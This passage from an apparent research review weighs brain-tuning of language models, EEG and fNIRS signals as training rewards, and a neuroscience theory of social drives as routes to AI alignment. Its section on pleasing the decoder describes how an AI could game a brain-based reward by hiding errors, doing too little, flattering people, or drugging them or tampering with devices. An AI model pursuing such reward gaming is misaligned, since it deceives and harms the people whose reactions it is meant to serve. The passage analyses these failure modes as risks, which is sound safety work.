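The most developed technique is brain-tuning, which means further training a model so that its internal activity better predicts recorded brain activity. The standard measure of success is the brain score. Researchers give the same text or audio to a person and to a model, and fit a linear map W from the model's internal activity h(x) to the person's brain activity y. They then test the map on passages that they held back:

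brain score = correlation between W·h(x) and y.

A score of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and a score of 0 would be a useless one. Neuroscientists often call this "brain alignment", which is misleading in a report on AI alignment because a model can have a high brain score and still behave terribly.

*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) uses two speech models with 90 million parameters each.

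1. Start with fMRI recordings of people listening to autobiographical stories from a radio programme. The three participants used for training each heard about 16 hours.
2. Pair every brain image, taken two seconds apart, with the latest ten seconds of audio. The extra audio allows for the delay in blood flow.
3. Map all the brains onto a common surface and keep the regions that process sound and language, about 30,000 measurement points in all.
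4. Add an output layer to the speech model that predicts the activity at each of those points.
5. Train the new layer, along with small adapters inside the model, to reduce the prediction error for each participant in turn. The adapters amount to 0.6% of the model's parameters.

Training took about six hours on two graphics processors. When the researchers fitted maps for people whose data was not used in training, they needed about a fifth as much fMRI data to match the original model's best brain score. With all the data, brain scores in language regions rose by up to 50%. The improvement carried over to a different set of stories and listeners.

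There is decent evidence that such models learn something about brains, not just about one kind of scanner. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that training on fMRI also helps to predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. A newer system, described in *RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, 2026), learned from brain recordings of six people watching the television series *Friends*. From audio alone, it could predict the average responses of groups that included 324 new people. This should make brain-tuning cheaper, but the average listener is a questionable guide to values, because people's values differ. Moussa and Toneva found that responses vary much more between people in higher language regions than in areas that process raw sound.

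The practical gains for the 2025 speech models were less impressive. Moussa and Toneva tested them on recognising phonemes and classifying types of sentence, and the brain-tuned models did better than the originals. With enough data, they matched a version of the speech model that the researchers had trained to imitate the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model anyone can download. So on these tasks, training on a text model's activity helped as much as training on hours of brain scans.

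In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead made models less brain-like. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. They trained one output layer to predict fMRI activity while training the rest of the model to make this harder, with a separate objective to preserve its ability to predict text. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but shuffled the order of the brain images.

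On more than 200 language tests, the models with lower brain scores did worse overall. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where one result narrowly missed statistical significance and another was inconsistent. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to have higher brain scores. These models beat the shuffled-data copies in every setting, but they did not always beat the original models, which had no extra training.

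Merlin and Toneva conclude that a resemblance to brain activity is important for linguistic competence, but none of their tests concerned values. Their results fit a more modest explanation equally well. The brain's language regions respond to meaning and grammar, so removing whatever predicts their activity probably also removes information about meaning and grammar. A model needs that information for language tasks whether or not it came from a brain.

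### The experiment on moral judgement

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, tested the idea on moral judgement. Their brain data came from an earlier fMRI experiment by Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which participants read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions, then rated each action from 1 to 4. Their behavioural data came from the commonsense part of ETHICS, a collection of moral questions that people have already answered.

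They trained four models from the BERT family, which classify text rather than write it. One output layer answered the ETHICS questions, and another predicted activity in 1,024 brain regions. In some runs they trained on ETHICS alone, and in others they added the fMRI data, either at the same time or one after the other. They also tried several ways of choosing which moments of each scan to use, and did 450 training runs in total.

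| Model | Parameters | Brain score, no further training | Brain score, ETHICS and fMRI | Mean accuracy, ETHICS only | Mean accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 million | Not listed | Not listed | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 333 million | 0.217 | 0.213 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 0.173 | 0.156 | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 864 million | 0.271 | 0.273 | 64.1% | 52.9% |

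The brain scores barely changed. The largest model's score rose from 0.271 to 0.273, a negligible difference given a standard deviation of about 0.1. Training that model on fMRI data first and ETHICS afterwards lowered its score to 0.237. Accuracy on the moral questions rose slightly for two models and fell for the other two.

Karpov and colleagues included the brain's visual regions as a control because they expected no improvement there. But the models predicted activity in those regions at least as well as in the regions for moral reasoning and for thinking about other minds. Some of the activity they predicted may therefore have had little to do with morality. The participants were reading, and the length and timing of the sentences could affect many parts of the brain.

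The training was meant to make the models more brain-like and then test whether this improved their moral judgement. It didn't make them more brain-like, so its failure doesn't show that brain data can't teach a model values.

The accuracy figures are also too noisy to detect a modest benefit. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so DeBERTa's average of 52.9% suggests that many of its runs failed to learn the task. The same model's ETHICS-only average comes from three runs, the best of which reached 92.3%. With that much variation, the apparent loss of eleven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

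Karpov et al. and Mineault et al. both suspect that the team had too little brain data. Moussa and Toneva's results support this, since brain scores kept rising as they added hours of recording. Mineault et al. recommend at least tens of hours from each participant, and ideally hundreds. They suggest recording people as they play games, such as Diplomacy, that involve cooperation, deception or ethical choices.

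More data might not be enough, though. In the speech experiments, the audio largely determined activity in the auditory and language regions. A moral judgement depends much more on the person making it, so the signal that people share may be weaker.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a modern language model and a large set of moral recordings. Andric's study is the closest later test of steering with brain data, but it wasn't designed to find values. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that users' EEG responses helped a system produce images they preferred, but that system used the brain signal to evaluate its output, like a reward.

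### Knowing what people value and acting on it

If a much larger experiment produced a model whose internal activity closely matched the brain activity of people making moral judgements, the model would represent human values well but might still not act on them. A successful fraudster, for example, needs an accurate idea of what the victim cares about, but uses it to deceive them.

Language models already seem to represent much of this without brain data. RoBERTa-large is tiny by current standards, yet its best run on ETHICS alone reached 91.8%. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) specialised three ordinary text models in six areas, including social thinking, either by instructing them to focus on the area or by training them on more text. Each specialised model tended to predict activity in the matching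 brain regions better than the others did. The effect was in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and statistically significant in 12. Training on irrelevant material, such as pirate English, had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that text-trained models may already contain representations of these functions, which specialisation makes more prominent.

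Ordinary training alone may raise brain scores. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 open models and found that training them to follow instructions substantially improved their match with fMRI data. Other groups disagree, including one cited by Sourati and colleagues that found no such benefit.

If the representations are mostly there already, ignorance is not the main reason that models misbehave. The Bing chatbot told a user to leave his wife, although its training data presumably included plenty of text in which people disapprove of saying that to a stranger. The problem was the link between that information and the output. Brain-tuning does not obviously fix this, because a model can meet the extra output layer's training target with features that have no influence on what it writes.

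Some designs would address this. Mineault and colleagues suggest having a model generate hidden symbols that stand for brain activity and then base its text on them, so that its output has to depend on the predicted brain state. They regard brain data as a form of process supervision, which trains a model on the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. A model that reached its decisions by a human-like process might cope better with unfamiliar situations than one that had only copied human judgments. That is the strongest reason to keep trying, but the evidence for it so far comes mainly from small experiments on other tasks.

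Brain data would also have to work better than cheaper ways of learning about the same process. Researchers have made vision models more robust by training them on people's judgments of which images are most alike, without using brain scans. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) applies a similar approach to the moral question of which patient should receive a transplant. The original language models had different priorities from people and never expressed indecision. After training on only 3,960 examples of human decisions, they predicted people's choices much better, and a substantial fraction of their answers were undecided. Donoso hopes to find hidden variables such as hesitation in brain scans, but the researchers in this study captured some hesitation by letting people say that they couldn't decide.

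## Can a brain signal serve as the reward for training an AI?

A brain signal may be able to serve as the reward for simple robot tasks. Researchers have added decoded brain responses to the reward of a simulated robot arm, and the arm then completed its task more often. Nobody appears to have trained a language model this way. The nearest experiment used EEG to judge generated images, and its decoder recovered less than a third of the information in a button press.

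A reward leaves an AI more freedom than brain-tuning does, because it scores only the model's behaviour, whereas brain-tuning sets a target for the model's internal activity. Training on a reward reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so the result depends heavily on what the score actually measures.

### Well-being and reactions

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes two versions of brain reward that have little in common beyond the hardware. One measures well-being across a population, for use in training later. The other uses a person's reaction to something the AI does or suggests as the reward in real time.

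The well-being proposal is much further from working. A reaction has an obvious cause, because the person has just seen the AI do something. Well-being also depends on sleep, health, money and other people, so the reward for helping someone on Monday might arrive on Thursday, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened that week. Developers would also need to put everyone's scores on a common scale before adding them up, and today's decoders often fail on new people. The proposal would also put brain-recording devices on much of humanity, which would risk mental privacy. Experiments so far have dealt with reactions to particular actions, so they are mainly relevant to the live loop.

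The live loop is hard to scale because reinforcement learning takes a lot of practice. Even a simple simulated arm may need 150,000 steps. Nobody could watch a large model make every attempt. Developers would probably record some reactions and train a reward model to predict the rest, as in RLHF.

### From an EEG response to a robot's next move

Most of this research uses error-related potentials, the brief EEG responses that occur when a person notices an error, including one made by another person or a machine. The response is involuntary, so in principle a robot could learn from a person who is watching it.

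*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) applied this to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The method has five steps.

1. Take an epoch, a short stretch of EEG that starts when the person sees what the robot did. Here it is two seconds long and comes from 32 electrodes. A filter keeps only the slow waves, between 1 and 20 cycles per second.
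2. Give the epoch to a decoder, a small neural network called EEGNet. It outputs p, the probability that the epoch contains an error-related potential. The researchers trained each participant's decoder on the other eleven participants.
3. Turn the probability into a reward of 1 − p. A confident detection of an error earns almost nothing, and an epoch with no sign of one earns almost 1.
4. Multiply this by a weight w and add it to the task reward, which the arm gets for delivering the can and loses for collisions. If p is 0.8 and w is 0.3, the brain signal contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If p is 0.1, it contributes 0.27.
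5. Update the policy, the part of the software that chooses actions. An algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, which suits feedback as scarce as EEG. It favours actions that lead to more total reward, but keeps some randomness so that the arm goes on exploring.

The brain signal is useful because the task reward is sparse. If the arm never delivers the can, it learns very little about which of its thousand movements were good. Kim and colleagues compared their method with the sparse reward alone and with a dense reward that engineers designed to favour movements close to an ideal path. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal, 54% with the dense reward and 0% with the sparse one. Most decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate. More accurate decoders generally went with better results, but some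 weak ones seemed to help too.

However, the EEG came from an existing dataset, not from people watching the arm learn, as Kim explains in a master's thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025). Ehrlich and Cheng had recorded it for an earlier study, in which twelve people watched a real robot do unexpected things. Kim replayed those recordings to the decoder while the simulated arm practised.

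The replay makes the result hard to interpret. Kim describes a stream of stored epochs but gives no rule for choosing an epoch to fit what the arm had just done. If a rule selected error epochs when the arm made a mistake, the evaluation of the arm came from that rule, and the EEG only added noise. If the epochs were replayed in order, the reward was unrelated to the arm's behaviour, and the improvement needs another explanation.

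At most, then, the experiment shows that an algorithm can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG. Kim and colleagues attribute the arm's longer routes to a human preference for keeping clear of obstacles, but nobody measured which routes these twelve people preferred, so the experiment can't show that their reactions taught the arm what they wanted.

### How much should the brain signal count?

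*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used the same EEG dataset and a similar task, with more training and five weights. It also changed the brain reward to 0.5 − p, so the reward is zero when the decoder is uncertain and negative when it confidently detects an error.

| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate (± spread) | Average collisions |
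|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The spreads are very large. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, so if the average is 0.37, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.48. A spread of 0.45 is close to that limit, which means that most results were near complete success or complete failure. Whether the rise from 0.22 to 0.37 is real depends on how many runs each average includes. With sixty independent runs per row (twelve decoders with five random starts each), the difference would be about two standard errors. With only five runs per row, it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose the weight of 0.3 after seeing the results for all five weights, which tends to overstate how well the chosen weight works.

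Kim and colleagues think that large weights amplify the noise in the EEG and make the arm too cautious. Collisions were fewest at a weight of 0.5, which fits that explanation. But in the experiment with Lee, the best of three weights was 0.7. The new formula probably doesn't explain the difference, because subtracting a constant 0.5 at every step doesn't, in principle, change which behaviour is best in episodes of fixed length. Developers would have to find the right weight for each task by trial and error, which removes some of the appeal of a reward meant to spare them such tuning.

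### Slower signals from blood oxygen

A group at Tufts University has tried fNIRS instead, which tolerates movement better than EEG but produces a signal that arrives five to seven seconds late. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. The software began each episode playing well but might later start to play badly. In the robot task, the arm sometimes moved smoothly to the wrong place and sometimes jerked about or dropped a block.

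The researchers then trained decoders to infer from the fNIRS signal how well the software was playing. They scored the decoders by F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases detected. The average F1 was 0.67 for telling good play from bad, against 0.50 for guessing, and 0.46 for telling apart three levels of play, against 0.33 for guessing. An earlier report on the same recordings, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), gave a figure of 72% for three levels, so the results seem to depend a good deal on how researchers prepare the data and train the decoders.

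The decoders were close to useless on new people, with two-level scores between 0.44 and 0.54. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised these scores only to between 0.52 and 0.57. The scores on people whose data the decoders were trained on may also be too high. Each decoder used windows of five to seven seconds that began one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. If some windows were in the training set and their neighbours were in the test set, a decoder could score well by recognising a particular stretch of recording. Santaniello and colleagues do not describe a precaution against this.

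In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) then used the decoded signal to train a simulated robot. They had recordings from 21 people, each paired with the robot actions that the person had seen or controlled. They trained the robot on those actions and tried several ways of including the brain signal.

Adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference, but adding it to the Q-values helped. A Q-value is the robot's estimate of the total future reward it can expect after taking a given action in a given situation, so changing it affects the robot's choices more directly. One likely reason adding the signal to the reward did so little is that the learning algorithm already handles sparse rewards well, because it treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the block ended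 up. The brain signal helped only early in training and made no difference once the robot was succeeding much more than 20% of the time.

Santaniello and colleagues tested whether the brain signal was responsible for the gains by deliberately corrupting the decoder's output. The gains shrank as the corruption increased, which is decent evidence that the output mattered. But they had trained the decoder to detect whether an action was close to what a near-optimal policy would have done, and they acknowledge that this label need not match what the participant thought. The robot's reward may therefore have been a noisy estimate, decoded from a human brain, of how closely its actions matched that policy.

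An experiment with a person in the loop avoids these problems. *Neuroadaptive haptics* (Gehrke, 2025) reports one in virtual reality, where a reinforcement learning agent adjusted the sensations of touch as participants handled virtual objects. The agent learned from participants' ratings in one condition and from their EEG responses to unexpected sensations in another. The EEG decoder worked fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.8, but the agent behaved erratically with both kinds of feedback. Gehrke thinks it probably had too few interactions to learn from. Because the ratings failed too, the experiment provides little evidence against EEG in particular, but it does show how quickly live training uses up participants' time.

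### Judging pictures by EEG

The experiment closest to aligning a generative model is *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, from March 2026. The interface is meant for people with severe paralysis, but all ten participants were healthy. Each completed 130 trials of about 28 seconds. They read a prompt, saw the image a model had generated from it, and pressed a button for "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". Then they judged the image again, and the researchers discarded trials where the two answers differed.

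The decoder used two seconds of EEG, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, to predict which button the person would press. It was right 80.7% of the time, with equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied cases. The researchers tried to exclude signals from the hand movement. Accuracy was highest one to two seconds before the press, and electrodes over the movement areas contributed least. Electrodes towards the back of the head, where the brain processes vision, were among the more informative, so the decoder may have responded to the picture itself as well as the person's opinion of it.

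The researchers then used the decoder in a feedback loop. If it classified the user as unsatisfied, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image model generated a new image. Success rates rose from 65% to 92% with OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator and from 3% to 28% with the older Stable Diffusion XL.

Those gains provide very little evidence about the value of the EEG. The brain signal only determines whether to make another attempt, and the language model that rewrites the prompt never receives it. The published comparison is between the first image and the final one. Isolating the effect of the EEG would require comparing the EEG loop with one that always rewrites the prompt the maximum number of times, and with one that uses the button.

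Donoso cites this experiment as possible early evidence for using neural signals in alignment. The experiment shows that EEG can reveal something about satisfaction. But the system never changed the image model's parameters, so the EEG was not a reward in the reinforcement learning sense.

### How much information is in a decoded judgment?

Evan Hubinger has asked how much meaningful data a person with a BCI would produce in 30 minutes, compared with someone just typing. The image experiment gives enough detail for a rough answer.

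With equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied cases, a button press carries one bit. A decoder that is right with probability q, and equally likely to err in either direction, carries

I = 1 + q·log₂(q) + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q).

For q = 0.807 this is about 0.29 bits. The figure is low for a decoder that is right 81% of the time because guessing would already be right 50% of the time, and nobody knows which of the decoder's answers are wrong. Using the decoder's confidence as well as its yes-or-no answer would add some information, though probably not enough to reach 0.4 bits.

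At 28 seconds a trial, 30 minutes allows about 64 judgments.

| Source | Bits per judgment | Bits in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded EEG | 0.29 | About 19 |
| Button press | 1 | About 64 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | At most 3.3 | At most about 213 |
| Typing at 40 words a minute | Not applicable | About 6,000 |

The figure for ratings assumes that people use all ten numbers equally often, so the true figure would be lower. The figure for typing assumes about 6,000 characters at roughly one bit each, because English is predictable. Much of what someone types has nothing to do with their preferences, but even if only one bit in a hundred reflected them, typing would still provide three times as many bits as the EEG.

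The comparison also favors the decoder. The researchers removed the trials in which people changed their minds, which would occur in real use, and the 28 seconds include pauses and a second rating that someone using only a button would not need.

The decoder learned to predict the button press, so its 19 bits shouldn't be added to the 64. If the person presses the button anyway, the experiment provides no evidence that the EEG adds any information. This interface would be useful to someone who can't press a button, for whom 0.29 bits is much better than nothing. But the software would need another way to find the right two seconds, because it currently counts back from the press.

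A reward this noisy can still be useful. If the decoder's errors are random, developers can average them out by collecting roughly three and a half times as many judgments. If the errors are systematic, for example because the decoder classifies surprise as dislike, more data will only make the AI learn the wrong thing more precisely.

### Where a brain signal could do better

An involuntary response, unlike a button press, doesn't interrupt what the person is doing. Suppose someone watches a robot that does something worth judging every two seconds, and one action in ten is an error. A decoder as accurate as the one for images would provide about 0.11 bits per action. This is lower than the earlier figure because most actions are fine, so guessing that an action is fine would usually be right even without the decoder. Over half an hour, the robot would take 900 actions, and the decoder would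 provide about 100 bits without any button presses.

That is a real advantage if the accuracy holds up, but only about a third of the alarms would be genuine (0.081 true alarms for every 0.254 in total). The advantage also depends on the person continuing to pay attention. Participants in Santaniello and colleagues' experiment described watching two of the three tasks as "boring", and the researchers suspect that boredom weakened the signal.

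Another hope is for a richer approval signal. A person who gives an answer 4 out of 10 may find it funny, slightly disgusting and not very convincing, and would struggle to rate all of those at once. A brain may register them separately. Donoso suggests extracting several such signals while people rate a language model's answers, and gives a formula for adding one of them to the objective of ordinary RLHF:

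J = E[ r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and E is the average over many of both. The first term, r, is the score from the usual reward model. B is a number from the brain's valuation regions, either measured directly or predicted by another model, and α sets how much B counts. π is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π_ref is the same probability before this stage of training. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities.

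Donoso points out that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little, since the developer is already paying people to evaluate answers. But EEG can't measure most of the valuation regions on Donoso's list well. fMRI would be more informative but also more expensive, because every rater would have to be in a scanner. The formula has not been tested experimentally with either method.

Donoso's more modest suggestion, that developers use a brain signal of confidence to weight each rating, seems more promising. A careless click would then count for less than a considered one. The person would still choose the answer, and a bad decoder would do limited harm. However, response times and a "not sure" button could provide some of the same information, and developers should try those first.

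### What the signal means

Like a decoder trained to recognise values, a decoder of approval has the problem that its labels must come from outside the brain. So far, they have come from button presses, errors that experimenters staged, or a computer's evaluation of good play.

This problem is serious but perhaps not fatal. A decoder trained on thousands of slightly unreliable answers can be more reliable than any one of them, because the random errors cancel out. Researchers could look for this effect in trials where people hesitate or contradict themselves, which may be the most interesting ones for alignment. The image researchers discarded those trials on the grounds that ambiguous reactions don't produce clear error signals.

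Even a perfectly decoded reaction can differ from the person's considered judgment. An error-related potential begins within a fraction of a second and reflects a clash with what the person expected, which is sometimes but not always a mistake. A correct medical diagnosis can be unwelcome, an unfamiliar step in a proof can look wrong, and a flattering answer can feel good for the few seconds that the EEG is recording. People often revise such reactions after thinking, and many would say that the revised judgment is the one that reflects their values. Developers could record people after they have reflected, but by then they could ask them for their judgment instead.

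A person also can't react to an error they don't notice. Someone who skims a long program and misses the security flaw will produce no error-related potential, so a reward of 1 − p would treat the flaw as good work. Ordinary ratings have the same weakness, but a rater can run the program, consult a colleague or take another day before deciding. The brain signal is recorded before any of that happens. The weakness also gets worse as AI systems become more capable, because people won't be able to spot as many of their errors at a glance.

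### Learning to please the decoder

A reinforcement learning system will increase its reward in an unintended way if that is easier than the intended way. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of punishing an AI for lying. Only lies that somebody detects can be punished, so in practice this is the same as punishing the AI for getting caught lying.

A reward based on error-related potentials inherently has this flaw, because it reinforces the absence of noticed errors. An AI could earn it by making fewer errors, by making them where nobody is looking, or by doing so little that there is nothing to notice. If Kim and colleagues are right about why the arm failed at high weights, that failure was a harmless example of doing too little, since the arm had few collisions but seldom delivered the can.

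A more capable AI could game the reward in two other ways. If developers replace people with a model that predicts their brain responses, as Donoso's formula allows, the AI may find answers that score highly with the model but would get little response from a real person. The formula's last term limits this by keeping the AI close to its starting point, but it also limits how much the AI can learn. If the loop includes real people, the AI could learn which tones, pictures or compliments produce the rewarded response, regardless of the answer's merits. In the well-being proposal, the extreme case is an AI that raises everyone's readings by giving people a drug or tampering with the devices.

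The signal's main attraction is that it is involuntary, which also makes the problem worse. Someone who recognises flattery can't easily avoid being pleased by it, but they can still refuse to click "Satisfied". A reward taken straight from the brain removes that chance to overrule their first reaction.

These objections are much weaker if nobody trains the AI on the signal. Developers could instead use error-related potentials to flag answers for a person to review. An AI that never receives the signal as a reward has less opportunity to learn how to suppress it, and a false alarm takes up only some of the reviewer's time.

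The case for using a brain signal as a reward needs evidence from a fairly simple experiment. Researchers would record EEG while people rate a language model's answers, then ask the same people for a considered judgment of those answers a day later. They would train one reward model on the ratings and the EEG, and another on the ratings, the response times and a scale from 1 to 10. If the model trained with EEG predicted the considered judgments better, the brain signal would be adding information that the cheaper measurements don't provide.

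## How do humans come to have values, and could an AI acquire them the same way?

People probably learn most of their values, guided by inborn drives that make some experiences pleasant and others unpleasant. An AI that learned in a similar way might end up with similar values if engineers gave it suitable drives. Nobody has tried this with a highly capable AI, and the neuroscience is incomplete. For example, the most detailed theory of compassion relies on a brain circuit that nobody has found.

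The brain reward route would base an AI's rewards on living people's reactions. The value formation route would instead give the AI a copy of the mechanisms that generate rewards inside a brain. It depends more on basic neuroscience, much of it in animals, than on implants or headsets. fMRI studies of moral judgement, like the one Karpov and colleagues drew on, help only a little, because they show which regions are active in adults who already have values.

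### A part that learns and a part that steers

The main theory comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute who trained as a physicist. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online introduction revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with built-in learning rules and a rough layout but random connection strengths, so its first outputs are useless. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in detail, including those that control vomiting, goosebumps and the response to hunger.

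The steering subsystem also sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks humans and squirrels have broadly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards social status. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* makes the same point with board games. A program that receives +1 for winning at Reversi becomes very good at Reversi. If the programmer flips the sign of the reward, the same program becomes very good at losing.

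Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from desires. An innate drive, such as hunger, is a circuit in the steering subsystem that produces positive or negative reward. A desire, such as wanting to get out of debt, is a learned concept that came to seem good in itself because it was active just before a reward. On this account, people arrive at moral principles by thinking about them and noticing that some feel right, largely because of social drives.

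Some evidence for the division is that the brain processes sensory input twice. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird. The visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so. A hardwired escape response therefore needs its own detector, and mice appear to have one in the brainstem. The Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work is by a neuroscientist who proposed a related view in 2016, that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

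Both halves of the theory can be challenged. Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists argue that infants have inborn knowledge of objects and people, which would make the cortex less blank than Byrnes supposes. Byrnes concedes that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because they define the term differently. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) discusses the puzzle of what, if anything, corresponds to a reward function in people. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explores the role of social learning in forming that function. If social learning shapes the reward function, a copy of the hypothalamus would capture only part of it.

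### How genes could attach a feeling to an idea

Fear of spiders is a fairly easy case. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to small skittering shapes and triggers alarm. But people also feel uneasy when told there is a spider behind them. They can't see it, so the alarm must come from the idea of a spider, which is in the cortex.

The cortex builds its ideas from experience. Byrnes compares the result to a vast unlabelled table with entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The pattern that stands for spiders differs from one person to the next, so genes can't connect it directly to a feeling of alarm. Social feelings are even harder to explain. Hearing that Xiu has a crush on someone can cause a very different reaction from hearing that Fang does, even though both pieces of news are made of the same kinds of sounds and ideas. This is a version of the symbol grounding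 problem, the question of how internal symbols become connected to what they stand for.

Byrnes proposed an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in 2024 and released a 26-page preprint of it in May 2026. It begins with small learning circuits called short-term predictors, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one learns to predict a reaction of the steering subsystem from whatever the cortex is doing. If x is the activity in the cortex, y is the actual reaction and ŷ is the predicted one, the simplest such circuit would change its connection strengths w by

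Δw = η(y − ŷ)x,

where η is the learning rate. After a few encounters with spiders, the predictor produces a high output whenever the idea of a spider is active. That output can itself trigger the alarm, so the thought alone becomes enough.

Suppose someone is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears. Without some safeguard, the predictor would link the singer to the alarm. Byrnes thinks the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, and that the predictor's learning rate, η, is above zero only while the person is attending to what they see. This would also keep the fear from fading. If the predictor kept learning from thoughts alone, anyone who shut their eyes and thought about a spider would gradually learn that spiders are harmless.

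### Compassion, step by step

Compassion needs something more, because the brainstem has to react to someone else's feelings. Suppose Ana meets her friend Zoe, who has had bad news.

1. Hardwired detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person". A predictor has learned to switch on the same signal when Ana only imagines someone.
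2. Since infancy, another predictor has been learning from Ana's own feelings. When Ana attends to her body, it learns which patterns in her cortex accompany real pleasure or displeasure.
3. The signal draws Ana's attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body.
4. The parts of Ana's cortex that represent feelings are now free of her own sensations. They settle into whatever fits Zoe, which is misery.
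5. The predictor from step 2 responds to this pattern as it would to Ana's own misery. It does not unlearn the link when Ana turns out to be fine, because its learning rate is zero while her attention is elsewhere.
6. The steering subsystem receives the displeasure signal and the other-person signal together. It treats the combination as another person's displeasure and converts it into a reward for Ana.

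The last step depends on what Zoe is to Ana. Byrnes draws it as a diagram, which in simplified form amounts to

reward = g × s × f × p.

Here g is 1 if the other-person signal is on and 0 if it isn't. The stakes s measure how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes ties to a brief rise in bodily arousal. The value of f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and p is the pleasure or displeasure that the other person seems to feel. If s = 1, f = 0.8 and p = −0.5, Ana receives −0.4, and she can end that unpleasantness by helping. If Zoe is an enemy and f = −0.8, Ana receives +0.4 from the same displeasure.

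Byrnes also argued in 2024 that the circuit should be especially active during eye contact or when someone says hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about Ana, so Ana learns to want people to feel good about her. In *Social drives 1*, from November 2025, Byrnes therefore splits the circuit's output into four kinds of reward.

| | Zoe is thinking about something else | Zoe is thinking about Ana |
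|---|---|---|
| Ana sees Zoe as a friend | Sympathy: Ana wants Zoe to be happy | Approval: Ana wants Zoe to like her |
| Ana sees Zoe as an enemy | Schadenfreude: Ana wants Zoe to suffer | Provocation: Ana wants to pick a fight |

Approval has the widest effects. People can get a little of it by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and Byrnes suspects they do this thousands of times a day. This leads people to feel pride and to want to live up to their self-image and follow their group's norms.

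The theory is attractive because it explains much of social life with a few parts. Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about the compassion circuit, which he calls "oversimplified at best". The theory implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what others feel, not to what they know or see. Yet people pity a cheerful man who hasn't heard that his house has burned down. Byrnes could reply that they are imagining how the man will feel later, but a theory that allows such replies is hard to refute with everyday examples.

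Researchers could test this more directly by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing the cells it sends signals to, and checking whether each group is active when an animal encounters or remembers a companion. A complete wiring map would make the search much easier.

### What experiments on social drives have found

There is good evidence that animals have an inborn need for company and that the hypothalamus helps to regulate it. In the most detailed study, published in 2025, Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues separated mice from their companions and later reunited them. After isolation the mice interacted more than usual, much as a hungry animal eats more, and this effect was far stronger in some strains than in others. The researchers found two groups of cells in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus. One was active during isolation and drove the mice to seek company, and the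 other was active on reunion and signalled that they had had enough. The mice needed touch to satisfy their need for company. Byrnes cites the study as evidence about loneliness.

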